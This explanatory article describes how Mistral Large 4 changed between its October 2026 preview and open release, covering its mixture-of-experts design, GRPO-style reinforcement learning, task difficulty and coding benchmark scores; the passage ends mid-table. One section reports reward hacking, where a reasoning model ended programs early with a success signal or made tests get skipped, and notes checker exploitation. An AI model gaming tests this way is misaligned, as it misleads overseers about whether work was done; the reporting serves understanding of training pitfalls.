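# How Mistral Large 4 was improved between its October 2026 preview and its open release

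## The two versions of Mistral Large 4 and the three weeks between them

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from the French company Mistral that takes in text and images and writes text. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview, which people could use over the internet but could not download. On 29 October it put out the final release, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. In between, Mistral kept training the model with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Mistral attributes large gains in coding and cybersecurity to about three weeks of this training.

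Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, the company has published open models since its first, Mistral 7B, and its models have generally trailed the top American systems. Its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, came out on 2 December 2025. Mistral (2025) lists it as deprecated from 31 October 2026, two days after the final release of Large 4, and now directs developers to the newer model.

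### A trillion parameters, of which each token uses a twentieth

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. Mistral's documentation lists a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for Large 4, which the company's announcements round to one trillion. It also lists a vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters, which turns an image into numbers the rest of the model can process. Large 4 can take about a million tokens into account at once, four times as many as Large 3.

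A conventional, "dense" model uses every parameter in its main layers to process every token. Large 4 is instead a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router. The router scores every expert for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), Large 4 sends each token through 4 of 128 experts, which may differ from one token to the next, plus one shared expert that processes every token. (Le Chonk is Mistral's nickname for the model, after internet slang for a very fat cat.) The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the sub-networks a subject. Any specialization develops during training and rarely matches a field that a person would name.

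Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process any one token. Mistral usually puts the number for Large 4 at 49 billion, a bit under 5% of the total. This number largely determines how much computing the model needs. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so Large 4 needs roughly 100 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need about 2 trillion. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because any expert might be needed for the next token and a computer running the model at normal speed has to keep all of them in memory. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, gives the size of the files as 1.1 terabytes at about one byte per parameter.

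Mistral Large 3 had 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion were active. Large 4 increased the total by more than half but the active parameters by only a fifth. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, describes this as part of a wider trend in which developers of very large open models add total capacity while using only a small fraction of the network at a time.

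### Pretraining, post-training and open weights

Mistral trained the model from scratch, rather than from another developer's weights, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen gives the figure as 4,000, which looks like rounding, and says training took roughly two months. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that the cluster is in France, draws 10 megawatts and is "a fraction of what all the competitors use". That comparison is hard to check because, as Franzen points out, competitors do not report their training compute in a uniform way.

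Training of this kind has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. Large 4's pretraining text covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge of language, facts and programming. The resulting model can continue text plausibly, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

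Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers commonly begin by training the model on examples of good answers, then move to reinforcement learning, where the model has no answer to copy and has to find one that scores well. Both stages normally change only the values of the parameters, not their number or arrangement. So when Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, it adjusted the same trillion parameters that the preview already had.

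"Open weights" refers to those numbers. Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. A company that publishes the weights lets others run the model on their own machines, train it further and keep it indefinitely. Stock's sales argument to regulated industries rests on that last point, because nobody can cut a customer off from a file the customer already holds. For the same reason, the publisher cannot recall or repair downloaded copies. Open weights are also not fully open source. They need not come with the training data or the training code, and, as Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) stresses, what a user may do with them depends on the licence.

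### From 6 to 29 October

On 6 October Mistral described the preview as public and invited anyone to try it through its API. Nolan later called it "a limited preview with select partners", which does not match Mistral's announcement. The confusion probably arose because, while the public used the ordinary API, a smaller group of security firms, vetted partners and state authorities tested the same model with lighter moderation.

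Mistral described the model as open-weight from the first day, although the weights were not yet available to download. Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, looked at Mistral's documentation on 9 October and found "Coming soon" in the columns for the weights and the licence. It also noted that Mistral had been candid about the schedule. The announcement promised the weights by the end of the month, and Franzen gave a more exact date of 27 October, three weeks after the preview. Mistral published the weights on Thursday 29 October, two days after that date but within the public deadline. *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026) introduced the model the same day on Hugging Face, the website where Mistral published the files.

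Mistral planned the extra training from the start. Before the preview opened, it told Franzen that it would use the period to continue reinforcement learning and tune the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training). Lample, now the company's chief scientist, said he expected the model to improve as reinforcement learning concluded. The preview model was therefore still in training, and the later gains came from three more weeks of that process, during which users were also sending feedback.

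At the preview, Mistral also said it would publish more details of the architecture, additional benchmark results and its post-training methodology while it worked towards the release. The final release came with more benchmark results, and anyone who downloads the files can inspect the architecture. The methodology matters most for understanding the three weeks, but it is hard to infer from the weights, which contain very little information about the tasks and scores used in training. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Mistral Large 4*, the day after the release, that a detailed technical report was still to follow.

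The licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. It allows people to use, change and redistribute the weights, including commercially, but a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Mistral also published a quantised version, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. This version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

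### 49 or 52 billion active parameters

Franzen gives 49 billion active parameters for the preview, and Stanciuc gives 52 billion for the final release. These figures could easily suggest that the model itself grew in October. If Mistral had changed the architecture between the two versions, it would be much harder to credit reinforcement learning with the change in scores.

The difference almost certainly comes from how the parameters are counted. Cornelißen, drawing on the Hugging Face model card (the description a developer publishes alongside a model's files), gives 49 billion active parameters per token, or 52 billion with the embeddings and the output layer. Maier and Unsloth explain the larger figure in the same way. The embeddings are a table at the model's input that holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The output layer turns the model's final internal state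 into a score for every possible next token. These two parts could plausibly account for the difference. If the vocabulary had 130,000 tokens, with 12,000 numbers for each, each part would hold about 1.6 billion parameters, and the two together about 3 billion.

Either count is reasonable. The model looks up only one row of the embedding table for each token it reads, which takes almost no computing, so leaving the table out better reflects the work involved. But the output layer does a full computation for every token the model writes, which is a reason to count it. Mistral has used both figures. The name of its Hugging Face repository ends in "1T-A52B", for one trillion parameters and 52 billion active.

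The dates are better evidence than the arithmetic. Le Recul found the 52 billion figure in Mistral's documentation on 9 October, three days into the preview and almost three weeks before the final release. The introduction to the model in the same documentation, labelled "Public Preview", gave 49 billion. Both figures were therefore in use during the preview, and the larger one cannot have resulted from later training. Mistral also did not mention a change of architecture in its account of the release.

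The two versions very probably share their architecture and pretraining, so a difference in their scores on the same test could come from the additional post-training, a change in how someone ran the test, or both. These causes are harder to separate because Mistral published only the final release's weights, and outsiders could use the preview only through Mistral's servers. Researchers cannot download both versions and run them side by side, so they have to rely largely on scores that Mistral or independent testers recorded while the preview was available.

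Some of the differences are in product design and can be seen without testing the model. The preview let users turn off the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or leave it on high. The final release has three reasoning modes, which control how much of this reasoning the model does. The price of using the model through Mistral's API also changed, but the size of the change depends on which preview price is used for comparison, because Mistral's documentation during the preview showed both the list prices and a second set exactly half as high.

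| | Preview (6 October 2026) | Final release (29 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining, and post-training up to early October | The same, plus about three weeks of reinforcement learning |
| Reasoning modes | None, high | Low, medium, high (default) |
| Price per million tokens, Mistral's API | List price $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output, shown beside $0.68 and $2.09 | $0.70 for input and $2.10 for output |
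| Availability | Mistral's API; lighter moderation for selected partners | Weights on Hugging Face; Mistral's API, OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft Foundry |

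## Reinforcement learning on harder tasks

### What Mistral has disclosed

Mistral has said little publicly about the three weeks. In its release post, it wrote that it had acted on feedback from the preview while continuing to scale up reinforcement learning, and that gains "continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation". It describes the training tasks as increasingly hard coding and cybersecurity problems. Stanciuc adds that customer feedback guided the training.

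"Guided" could mean several things. In the one documented example, Stanciuc reports that early testers asked for more control over how long the model thinks, and that Mistral responded with the low and medium reasoning modes. For coding and cybersecurity, the most likely explanation is that engineers built training tasks similar to those the preview had failed. Mistral could also have changed how it scored attempts, or used customers' ratings as scores. The company has not said which of these it did.

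Mistral has not published the reinforcement learning algorithm, the number of tasks, their source, how it checked the answers, or how much compute the training used. By comparison, DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model gave the number of coding-agent tasks (about 25,000) and the cost of post-training (more than a tenth of the cost of pretraining).

Mistral's training cluster has 3,800 GPUs, so three weeks of training could have used at most about 1.9 million GPU-hours, roughly a third of what two months would use at the same rate. The actual figure was probably well below that because, according to Mistral's October announcement, the same infrastructure was also serving the public preview.

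### From a task to an update

In June 2025 Mistral released Magistral, its first reasoning model (a model trained to write out its working before it answers), and published a detailed account of the reinforcement learning behind it. The company has not confirmed that it trained Large 4 in the same way. The Magistral account is still the best available guide to Mistral's approach, and most of the techniques it describes are standard in the field.

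The process starts with a task whose answer can be checked automatically. Magistral's tasks were mathematics problems with a known final answer and programming problems with tests. The model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one may use a working approach while another goes wrong early.

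A checking program then grades every attempt. For a programming problem, Magistral's checker ran the model's code on 20 tests chosen at random from all those for that problem. It used the same 20 for the whole group, so no attempt could score higher because its tests were easier. The code had to pass all of them, each within four seconds. Success earned 0.9 points, on top of 0.1 for an answer in the required format. Smaller adjustments discouraged very long answers and rewarded the model for reasoning in the user's language.

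Training scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so a rare success counts for much more than a routine one. As a simplified example, suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If two of eight attempts pass, the group's average is 0.25, so each success gets a relative score of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If seven of the eight pass, the average is 0.875, so each success gets +0.125 and the one failure gets −0.875.

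The training software then changes the weights slightly to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in attempts with negative scores less probable. It repeats the whole cycle with new problems and the updated model. The method can reinforce a solution that no person thought of, as long as the model sometimes finds it by itself.

This family of methods is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. An older, widely used method trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computing that the second model would need.

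In Mistral's version, the relative score of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The software then rescales these scores across a larger batch of attempts, by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to get $\hat{A}_i$. Training adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to increase the following quantity, averaged over many problems:

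$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right]$$

Here $o_i$ is the text of attempt $i$ and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives token $t$ of that attempt, divided by the probability it gave that token when it generated the attempt. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely. $J$ increases when the ratio rises for an attempt with a positive score or falls for one with a negative score.

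The "clip" part limits how far this goes. Once a token from a good attempt has become more probable by a factor of $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, raising its probability further does not increase $J$ until the software collects new attempts. This guards against a few lucky answers changing the model a lot. Mistral set $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.26 to 0.28, somewhat above the common value of 0.2. The looser limit mainly helps unlikely tokens. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can only rise to about 1.2%, so an unusual but useful reasoning step would take many updates to become common.

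Mistral also left out a term that many versions of GRPO include, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a saved copy of its starting point. Mistral found that the model drifted a long way anyway, and that keeping the copy was not worth the computation. It also discarded every group in which all the attempts earned the same reward, because every relative score in such a group is zero and the model can't learn from it.

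Much of the engineering goes into keeping the GPUs busy. When Mistral trained Magistral, some GPUs generated attempts, others updated the weights, and separate checkers graded the results. A hard problem can take many times as long as an easy one, so waiting for the slowest attempt before each update would leave most of the hardware idle. Mistral instead sent new weights to the generating GPUs during an attempt, so the start of a long answer could come from a slightly older version of the model than the end.

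Large 4's training probably differed from Magistral's in some respects. The two models are sixteen months apart, and Magistral's programming problems called for a single answer rather than a long session with tools. Large 4 is also a mixture of experts. The software that writes attempts and the software that updates weights do arithmetic slightly differently, and a tiny difference can lead the router to choose other experts for the same token. The update then adjusts parameters that weren't used to write that token. DeepSeek solved this for V3.2 by recording which experts the model had used for each token and using the same ones during the update. Mistral would have needed either a similar solution or evidence that the problem was small enough to ignore.

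### Why the tasks have to get harder

The rule about identical rewards explains why a model can exhaust a set of tasks. Take a task that the model passes with probability $p$, and suppose it makes eight independent attempts. All eight pass with probability $p^8$, and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. The group carries a signal in every other case, so the probability of a signal is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

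Dividing eight by this number gives the average number of attempts the model has to make for each group that is of any use.

| Pass rate | Groups with a signal | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 80% | 83% | 10 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

Training moves tasks down this table. A task that the model solved half the time in the first week gives a signal in nearly every group. If training raises the pass rate to 95%, two thirds of the groups are wasted, and at 99% more than nine tenths are. This wastes a lot of compute when a single attempt at an agentic coding task can run to millions of tokens. Larger groups don't help much. With 64 attempts at a task that the model passes 99% of the time, 47% of groups carry a signal, but each group uses eight times as many attempts, so a useful group takes about 135 attempts, compared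 with 104 for groups of eight.

The table is symmetrical, so a task with a 1% pass rate wastes as many attempts as one with a 99% pass rate. But the harder task is still more valuable. When one attempt in eight succeeds at a very hard task, that attempt's relative score is +0.875, and the update reinforces something the model can hardly do yet. The model has little left to learn from a task it has mastered, but a hard task may become useful later, once the model has improved on related ones.

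An experiment from March 2025 gives some idea of how much the wasted groups hold back training. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. One of its changes was to discard groups with identical rewards and keep sampling until the batch was full of useful ones. With the other changes in place, the model scored 42% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and adding this one raised the score to 50%. The experiment tested the effect of wasted groups, which are the reason harder tasks are needed, but it did not test harder tasks themselves.

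For Magistral, Mistral controlled difficulty both before and during training. It first had an older model, Mistral Large 2, attempt each mathematics problem 16 times, and removed the problems it never solved or solved too easily. But a weak model will fail at many problems that would be ideal for a stronger one. Mistral therefore used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and had that better model grade the whole original collection again. Of about 500,000 problems in a usable format, 38,000 remained. Mistral filtered its programming problems separately and kept 35,000.

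As the larger Magistral Medium improved, Mistral removed problems that the model had completely solved and added harder ones that the company had set aside earlier. It also raised the length at which the penalty for long answers began, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000. Harder problems often need longer reasoning, and a model that runs out of space fails even if its approach was good. Over the full training, Magistral Medium's score rose from 27% to 74% on the 2024 AIME and from 29% to 59% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Mistral did not publish a comparison run with constant difficulty, so it isn't possible to say how much of this gain came from the harder problems.

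By the same arithmetic, gains from a fixed set of tasks almost inevitably saturate, because the signal disappears as the model masters them. If Large 4's gains show no signs of saturation, as claimed, Mistral had not yet run out of tasks that were hard enough to be useful but that the model could sometimes solve. That seems plausible after only three weeks.

Maier calls the claim a forecast, not a result. This is a little unfair to the part about the past, because Mistral's engineers would know whether scores had flattened by 29 October, though outsiders can't check it. "Accelerate" is also a stronger claim than "no saturation", and showing acceleration takes at least three measurements. The public comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, has only two, 28% for the preview and 41% for the final release.

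Even real acceleration would be weak evidence about how much improvement is left. In October 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities published ScaleRL, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with the computing spent on reinforcement learning. They found S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off towards a ceiling. Gains accelerate in the lower half of such a curve, wherever the ceiling is. With well-behaved methods, the researchers could predict the later part of a run from the earlier part, which they checked on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Outsiders could try the same prediction if Mistral published a training curve for Large 4. Lample told Franzen that he expected further improvement partly because Mistral was expanding its training capacity. That would move the model along such a curve but would not necessarily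 raise its ceiling.

### Training a model to work with tools

Agentic coding needs a more elaborate test environment than a programming puzzle does. A typical task consists of a past version of a real software project, a description of a bug, and a set of tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. The training software puts the project in a container, an isolated space where the model can run commands without affecting anything else. The model writes a command, the container runs it, and the software adds the output to the model's input. This repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the model submits its change or reaches a limit, and the tests run only after that.

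The update is much the same as before, except that it skips the tokens that came from the container, since the model did not write them. The harder problem is that a single result is used to score every step in the session. If the model reads the wrong file, recovers and eventually fixes the bug, the update makes reading the wrong file more likely along with the fix. Training separates the useful steps from the rest only over many attempts, because the useful steps appear more often in sessions that succeed.

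Cybersecurity tasks can take a similar form. Suppose a known flaw crashes an older version of a program when it reads a certain file. If the task is to reproduce the flaw, a checker can test whether the model's file crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. If the task is to repair the flaw, the checker can run the crashing file against the patched program, then run the project's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. Mistral has not described its own cybersecurity tasks, but the skills it emphasizes in the final release are finding, reproducing and patching flaws, which are all well suited to automatic checks.

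Work published in 2025 shows that such training can produce large gains in coding. The cloud company Nebius started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba that solved 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. Nebius first trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which raised the score to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Partway through the reinforcement learning, Nebius doubled the amount of text the model could handle in one session and cut the training set from about 7,200 tasks to about 2,000, removing those the model now solved most of the time and those it kept failing. This applied the Magistral recipe to agents, and again the published scores don't separate the effect of the harder tasks from that of the higher text limit.

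Large 4 started from a much stronger position than Qwen2.5-72B, so we can't use the Nebius result to estimate how much Large 4 would improve in three weeks. But the result does make the kind of explanation Mistral gave credible. A gain of 13 percentage points from additional reinforcement learning would be consistent with what others have reported.

### Impossible tasks, faulty tests and narrow gains

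As tasks are made harder, the model eventually fails to solve some of them at all. Every attempt at such a task earns zero, so the group of attempts has no effect on training, however much computing it took. One remedy is partial credit, which Mistral tried with Magistral by rewarding code in proportion to the number of tests it passed. Far fewer groups had identical rewards, so training discarded less data, but the resulting model scored two percentage points lower on LiveCodeBench. Mistral attributed the drop to a misleading signal from partial credit. A program that ignores the difficult part of a problem may still pass most of the tests, and training then reinforces an approach that can never fully work.

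Even if a solution must pass every test, it can still be wrong, because the tests can miss errors. In 2025 a project called UTBoost wrote additional tests for SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect changes that the original tests had accepted. Accepting an incorrect solution on a benchmark inflates the score, while accepting one in training adjusts the model towards that solution and others like it.

A model can also learn to get around the tests altogether. In March 2025, OpenAI described two cases from training one of its reasoning models on coding tasks. In one, the model's code ended the program before the tests had finished, using a signal that normally indicates success. In the other, the code triggered an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Training reinforced both tricks because they worked on many different tasks, allowing the model to earn the reward without solving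 the problem it was given. OpenAI's engineers had to find and close these loopholes.

Harder tasks make this problem worse because faulty tasks become a larger share of the collection as easier ones are removed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tasks, or 2%, have faulty tests that reject every correct solution. If the model learns to solve 8,000 of the sound tasks reliably and the engineers remove them, the faulty tasks make up 10% of what remains. Removing tasks that the model never passes will catch most of them. The model sometimes passes the others, but only with a wrong solution or a trick, since their tests reject every correct solution. By the arithmetic above, these tasks look ideal because they have a low pass rate and a strong signal.

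Developers can reduce this risk by checking their tasks against the model's own answers. For Magistral, Mistral removed mathematics problems when most of the model's attempts gave the same answer but the official answer was different, assuming that the official answer was probably wrong. This filter is sensible, though it will sometimes remove a good problem that contains a common trap. It also works less well for software, where two correct changes may look very different. Mistral has not said how it checked the tasks it used in October, which may be the most important missing detail for judging the quality of the training.

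The remaining worry is that the model improves only at tasks like the ones it trained on, and the evidence on this is mixed. Mistral tested it while developing Magistral by training a 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and, separately, on programming alone.

| Training | 2024 AIME (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.2% | 22.7% |
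| Mathematics only | 62.5% | 38.3% |
| Programming only | 49.7% | 42.7% |

Training on mathematics and training on programming each helped considerably with the other subject. Training on mathematics alone produced more than three quarters of the programming gain that came from training on programming. Meta found something similar with SWE-RL, a method it published in February 2025. It trained a version of Llama 3 on real software changes, rewarding the model according to how closely its change resembled the developers' own. The model improved on five kinds of task outside its training, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a version trained by imitation got worse on average.

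DeepSeek's results with V3.2 suggest the opposite. The company wanted its model to handle many kinds of tools, but reinforcement learning on coding and web search alone did not improve the model's scores on benchmarks of general tool use. Training on a wide range of artificial tasks did improve them, even though the tasks were not drawn from the benchmarks.

These results are compatible if what carries over is mainly the habit of careful reasoning. Magistral's starting model had little of that habit, so training in one subject could help it in the other. At the preview, Large 4 already had a high reasoning mode and had been through reinforcement learning, so I expect more of its October gains to be specific to coding and cybersecurity.

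### The same environment as Forge

In its October announcement, Mistral wrote that Large 4 uses "the same training, customization, and RL environment" that it offers customers through Mistral Forge, its product for companies that want to train and adapt their own models.

Mistral probably uses "environment" here to mean the software that runs the training, which generates attempts, sends them to checkers, computes the relative scores and updates the weights. In reinforcement learning, the word usually means the setting in which a model attempts a task, such as a container with a software project and its tests. A company can sell access to its training software without handing over the tasks it used for its own model. The statement dates from the start of the preview, so it describes the system Mistral had then. The company would have had little reason to replace that system for a three-week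 run.

In the same passage, Mistral says it worked with companies in finance, engineering, manufacturing and other industries to train Large 4. Mistral does not specify in the announcement what they contributed, though some may have supplied tasks, data or expert advice. Sharing a training system with customers does not imply that their private data went into the model.

The October training did not depend on a system reserved for Mistral's own researchers, so a customer such as a bank could, in principle, take the final release and continue reinforcement learning on bugs from its own software. The bank would need containers to run its programs, tests that reliably distinguish good repairs from bad ones, and enough tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. Forge can supply the training software, but people who know the bank's code would probably still have to do much of the work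 of building and checking those tasks.

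## Coding scores before and after

Mistral's main evidence that the three weeks of training worked is the rise from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and those two scores are probably comparable. On the Coding Agent Index, which combines Terminal-Bench with two other tests, the preview scored 49.8% and the final release 48%, but these scores are probably not comparable. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, publishes the index, and in October it replaced one of the three tests and changed the grading of another.

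### What the three tests ask

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. Stanford researchers and the Laude Institute develop it with open-source contributors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, it covers software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Judging by their names, the tasks include switching over a live database, modelling an impeller in a design program and transcribing four-part singing from a recording. An attempt at a task succeeds only if it passes all of that task's tests. In late November 2026 the highest score was 67%.

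The tasks and their reference solutions are public, and the model has internet access, so it could look up an answer instead of working it out. According to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German documentation of the index as it stood in September, a second AI agent checks for this by reading the complete record of every passing attempt. The attempt scores zero if the model tampered with the tests, obtained the reference solution or gave a value that it never computed. It still counts if the model searched for the solution, didn't find it and then solved the task itself.

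DeepSWE v1.1 tests longer software engineering tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* attributes it to the company Datacurve and describes 113 problems in five programming languages, each with only a brief prompt. The model has to change an existing project, for example by adding support for multipart responses (several pieces of content in one reply) to HTTPX, a Python library for web requests. Artificial Analysis blocks internet access while the model works, then checks the finished change in a separate environment and marks the attempt as a pass or a fail.

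SWE-Atlas-QnA, from the data company Scale AI, has 124 questions about how existing code behaves. The model has to trace the code and explain it in writing, and it fails if it changes any of the project's files. Another language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, 1,306 in total or about 10.5 per question, and an answer has to meet all of its criteria to pass.

In each test the model attempts every task three times. An attempt that runs out of time, or that a safety refusal blocks, scores zero. Artificial Analysis averages the three results for each task, then averages across tasks. The index is the simple mean of the three test scores. Mistral gave the preview's scores as 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench, so

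$$\frac{61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3}{3} = 49.8$$

Because each test has the same weight, a single Terminal-Bench task counts almost twice as much as a single SWE-Atlas question.

### Whether 13 points could be luck

With 66 tasks and three attempts at each, a Terminal-Bench score is the percentage of 198 attempts that passed. The preview passed 56 (28.3%), and the final release passed 81 or 82, both of which round to 41%. The gain is therefore 25 or 26 more passes.

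A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the score would vary somewhat if Artificial Analysis repeated the test. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. If every attempt were an independent draw with the same chance of success, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.283 \times 0.717}{198} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{198}} \approx 0.047$$

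or 4.7 percentage points. The gain is about 2.7 times as large as that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 22 points. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

This calculation overstates the variation between runs in one respect. Some tasks are easy for the model and others are far beyond it, and a task it always passes or always fails adds no variation. A model that solved the same 28% of tasks every time would always get the same score. Luck in individual attempts is therefore not a good explanation for the final release doing better than the preview on these particular 66 tasks.

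It is harder to know how far the gain extends to other terminal tasks, because 66 tasks is a small sample. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so neither can have benefited from an easier set, and the uncertainty in the gain depends on how consistent the improvement was from task to task. If the versions had attempted separate sets of 66 tasks, and all three attempts at a task always gave the same result, the standard error of the gain would be about 8 points, and a 13-point gain would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

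Suppose each version either always or never solved a given task, and the final release solved nine more tasks than the preview. If it solved 11 tasks that the preview failed and failed 2 that the preview solved, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the improvement would very likely carry over to similar tasks. If those numbers were 20 and 11, the standard error would be about 8 points, and there would be considerable doubt about whether the improvement would carry over. Mistral's announcements give only the totals, which would be the same in both cases.

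Mistral chose to show a before-and-after comparison for only one of the three tests it had used for the preview, Terminal-Bench. If it picked the test with the largest gain, luck would on average have inflated that gain somewhat. With only three tests to choose from, this effect is probably small compared with 13 points.

### Who measured the preview's 28%

Mistral described the preview's score in two different ways. On 6 October, it wrote in a footnote that Artificial Analysis had privately evaluated the model on all three tests "ahead of the harness' public launch". A harness is the software that gives a model tools, sets limits and records results during a test. On 29 October, Mistral labelled the preview's 28% as self-reported in its chart of Terminal-Bench scores.

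Both descriptions can be true. Artificial Analysis could have run the tests and given the results to Mistral, which then published them. Mistral expected the scores to appear on the public index once the harness launched. If Artificial Analysis had not added them by the end of October, when the preview was about to be replaced anyway, "self-reported" would be a reasonable label for a number that only Mistral had published.

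The scores support this reading. The 28.3% fits three attempts at each of the 66 tasks, with 56 passes in 198 attempts. It doesn't fit two attempts per task, or one, where 18 passes would give 27.3% and 19 would give 28.8%. The other two scores also fit three attempts per task but not one or two, with 209 passes in 339 attempts on DeepSWE and 221 in 372 on SWE-Atlas-QnA. Three attempts per task is also the procedure Artificial Analysis uses for its index. The match makes it unlikely that the 28% came from a quick internal run under different rules, though Mistral could have copied the procedure and run the tests itself.

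Artificial Analysis ranks combinations of a model, a harness and its settings, and notes in *Coding Agent Benchmarks* that these choices can materially change the result. Franzen made a similar point about DeepSWE when the preview opened. The final release's 41% comes from the Coding Agent Index. Mistral had said the preview's results would appear there once the harness was public, so the two scores probably used the same harness. Mistral did not name the harness in either announcement, and its developers could have improved it during those three weeks.

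Even with an identical harness, some of the gain could come from things other than better programming. The final release writes 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench, so it should finish more tasks before the time limit. That helps users, and the training may well have caused it, but it is different from being able to solve tasks the preview could not. Another possible cause is the limit on how much text the model can handle at once, which Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page comparing the company's models, lists as 524,000 tokens for the preview and a million for the final release. A higher limit would help in very long sessions, although many harnesses summarize the earlier part of a session to stay within the limit.

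Terminal-Bench also had faults. In November its developers released version 4.1, which keeps the same 66 tasks but updates the programs that check the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that some of the old checkers rejected valid solutions, and that others ran the model's code during grading with too little protection against manipulation. Wrong rejections would tend to lower both scores. The weak protection is more of a concern for the final release, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a checker. Artificial Analysis reviewed passing attempts for this behaviour, so exploitation probably explains little of the gain. Scoring both the preview and the final release with the new checkers would give a better comparison.

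### Why the index score went down

If the final release's 48% came from the same index as the preview's 49.8%, its average on DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA must have fallen from 60.6% to about 51.5%. The three scores in the index would have to add up to 144, and Terminal-Bench accounts for 41 of that, which leaves 103 for the other two. Rounding changes the 51.5% by at most about one point.

A fall of nine points is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of the change in this average, calculated as above, is about 2.6 points. Either the model had become much worse at two kinds of coding, or the index had changed.

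The index had changed. Artificial Analysis documents three versions from the autumn of 2026:

| Version | In use | Software engineering | Terminal work | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | September to October | DeepSWE v1.1, 113 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA, 124 questions |
| 2.0 | October to November | FrontierCode v1.1, 100 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, the same 124 questions with new grading |
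| 2.1 | From November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, 132 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.1, 66 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 questions |

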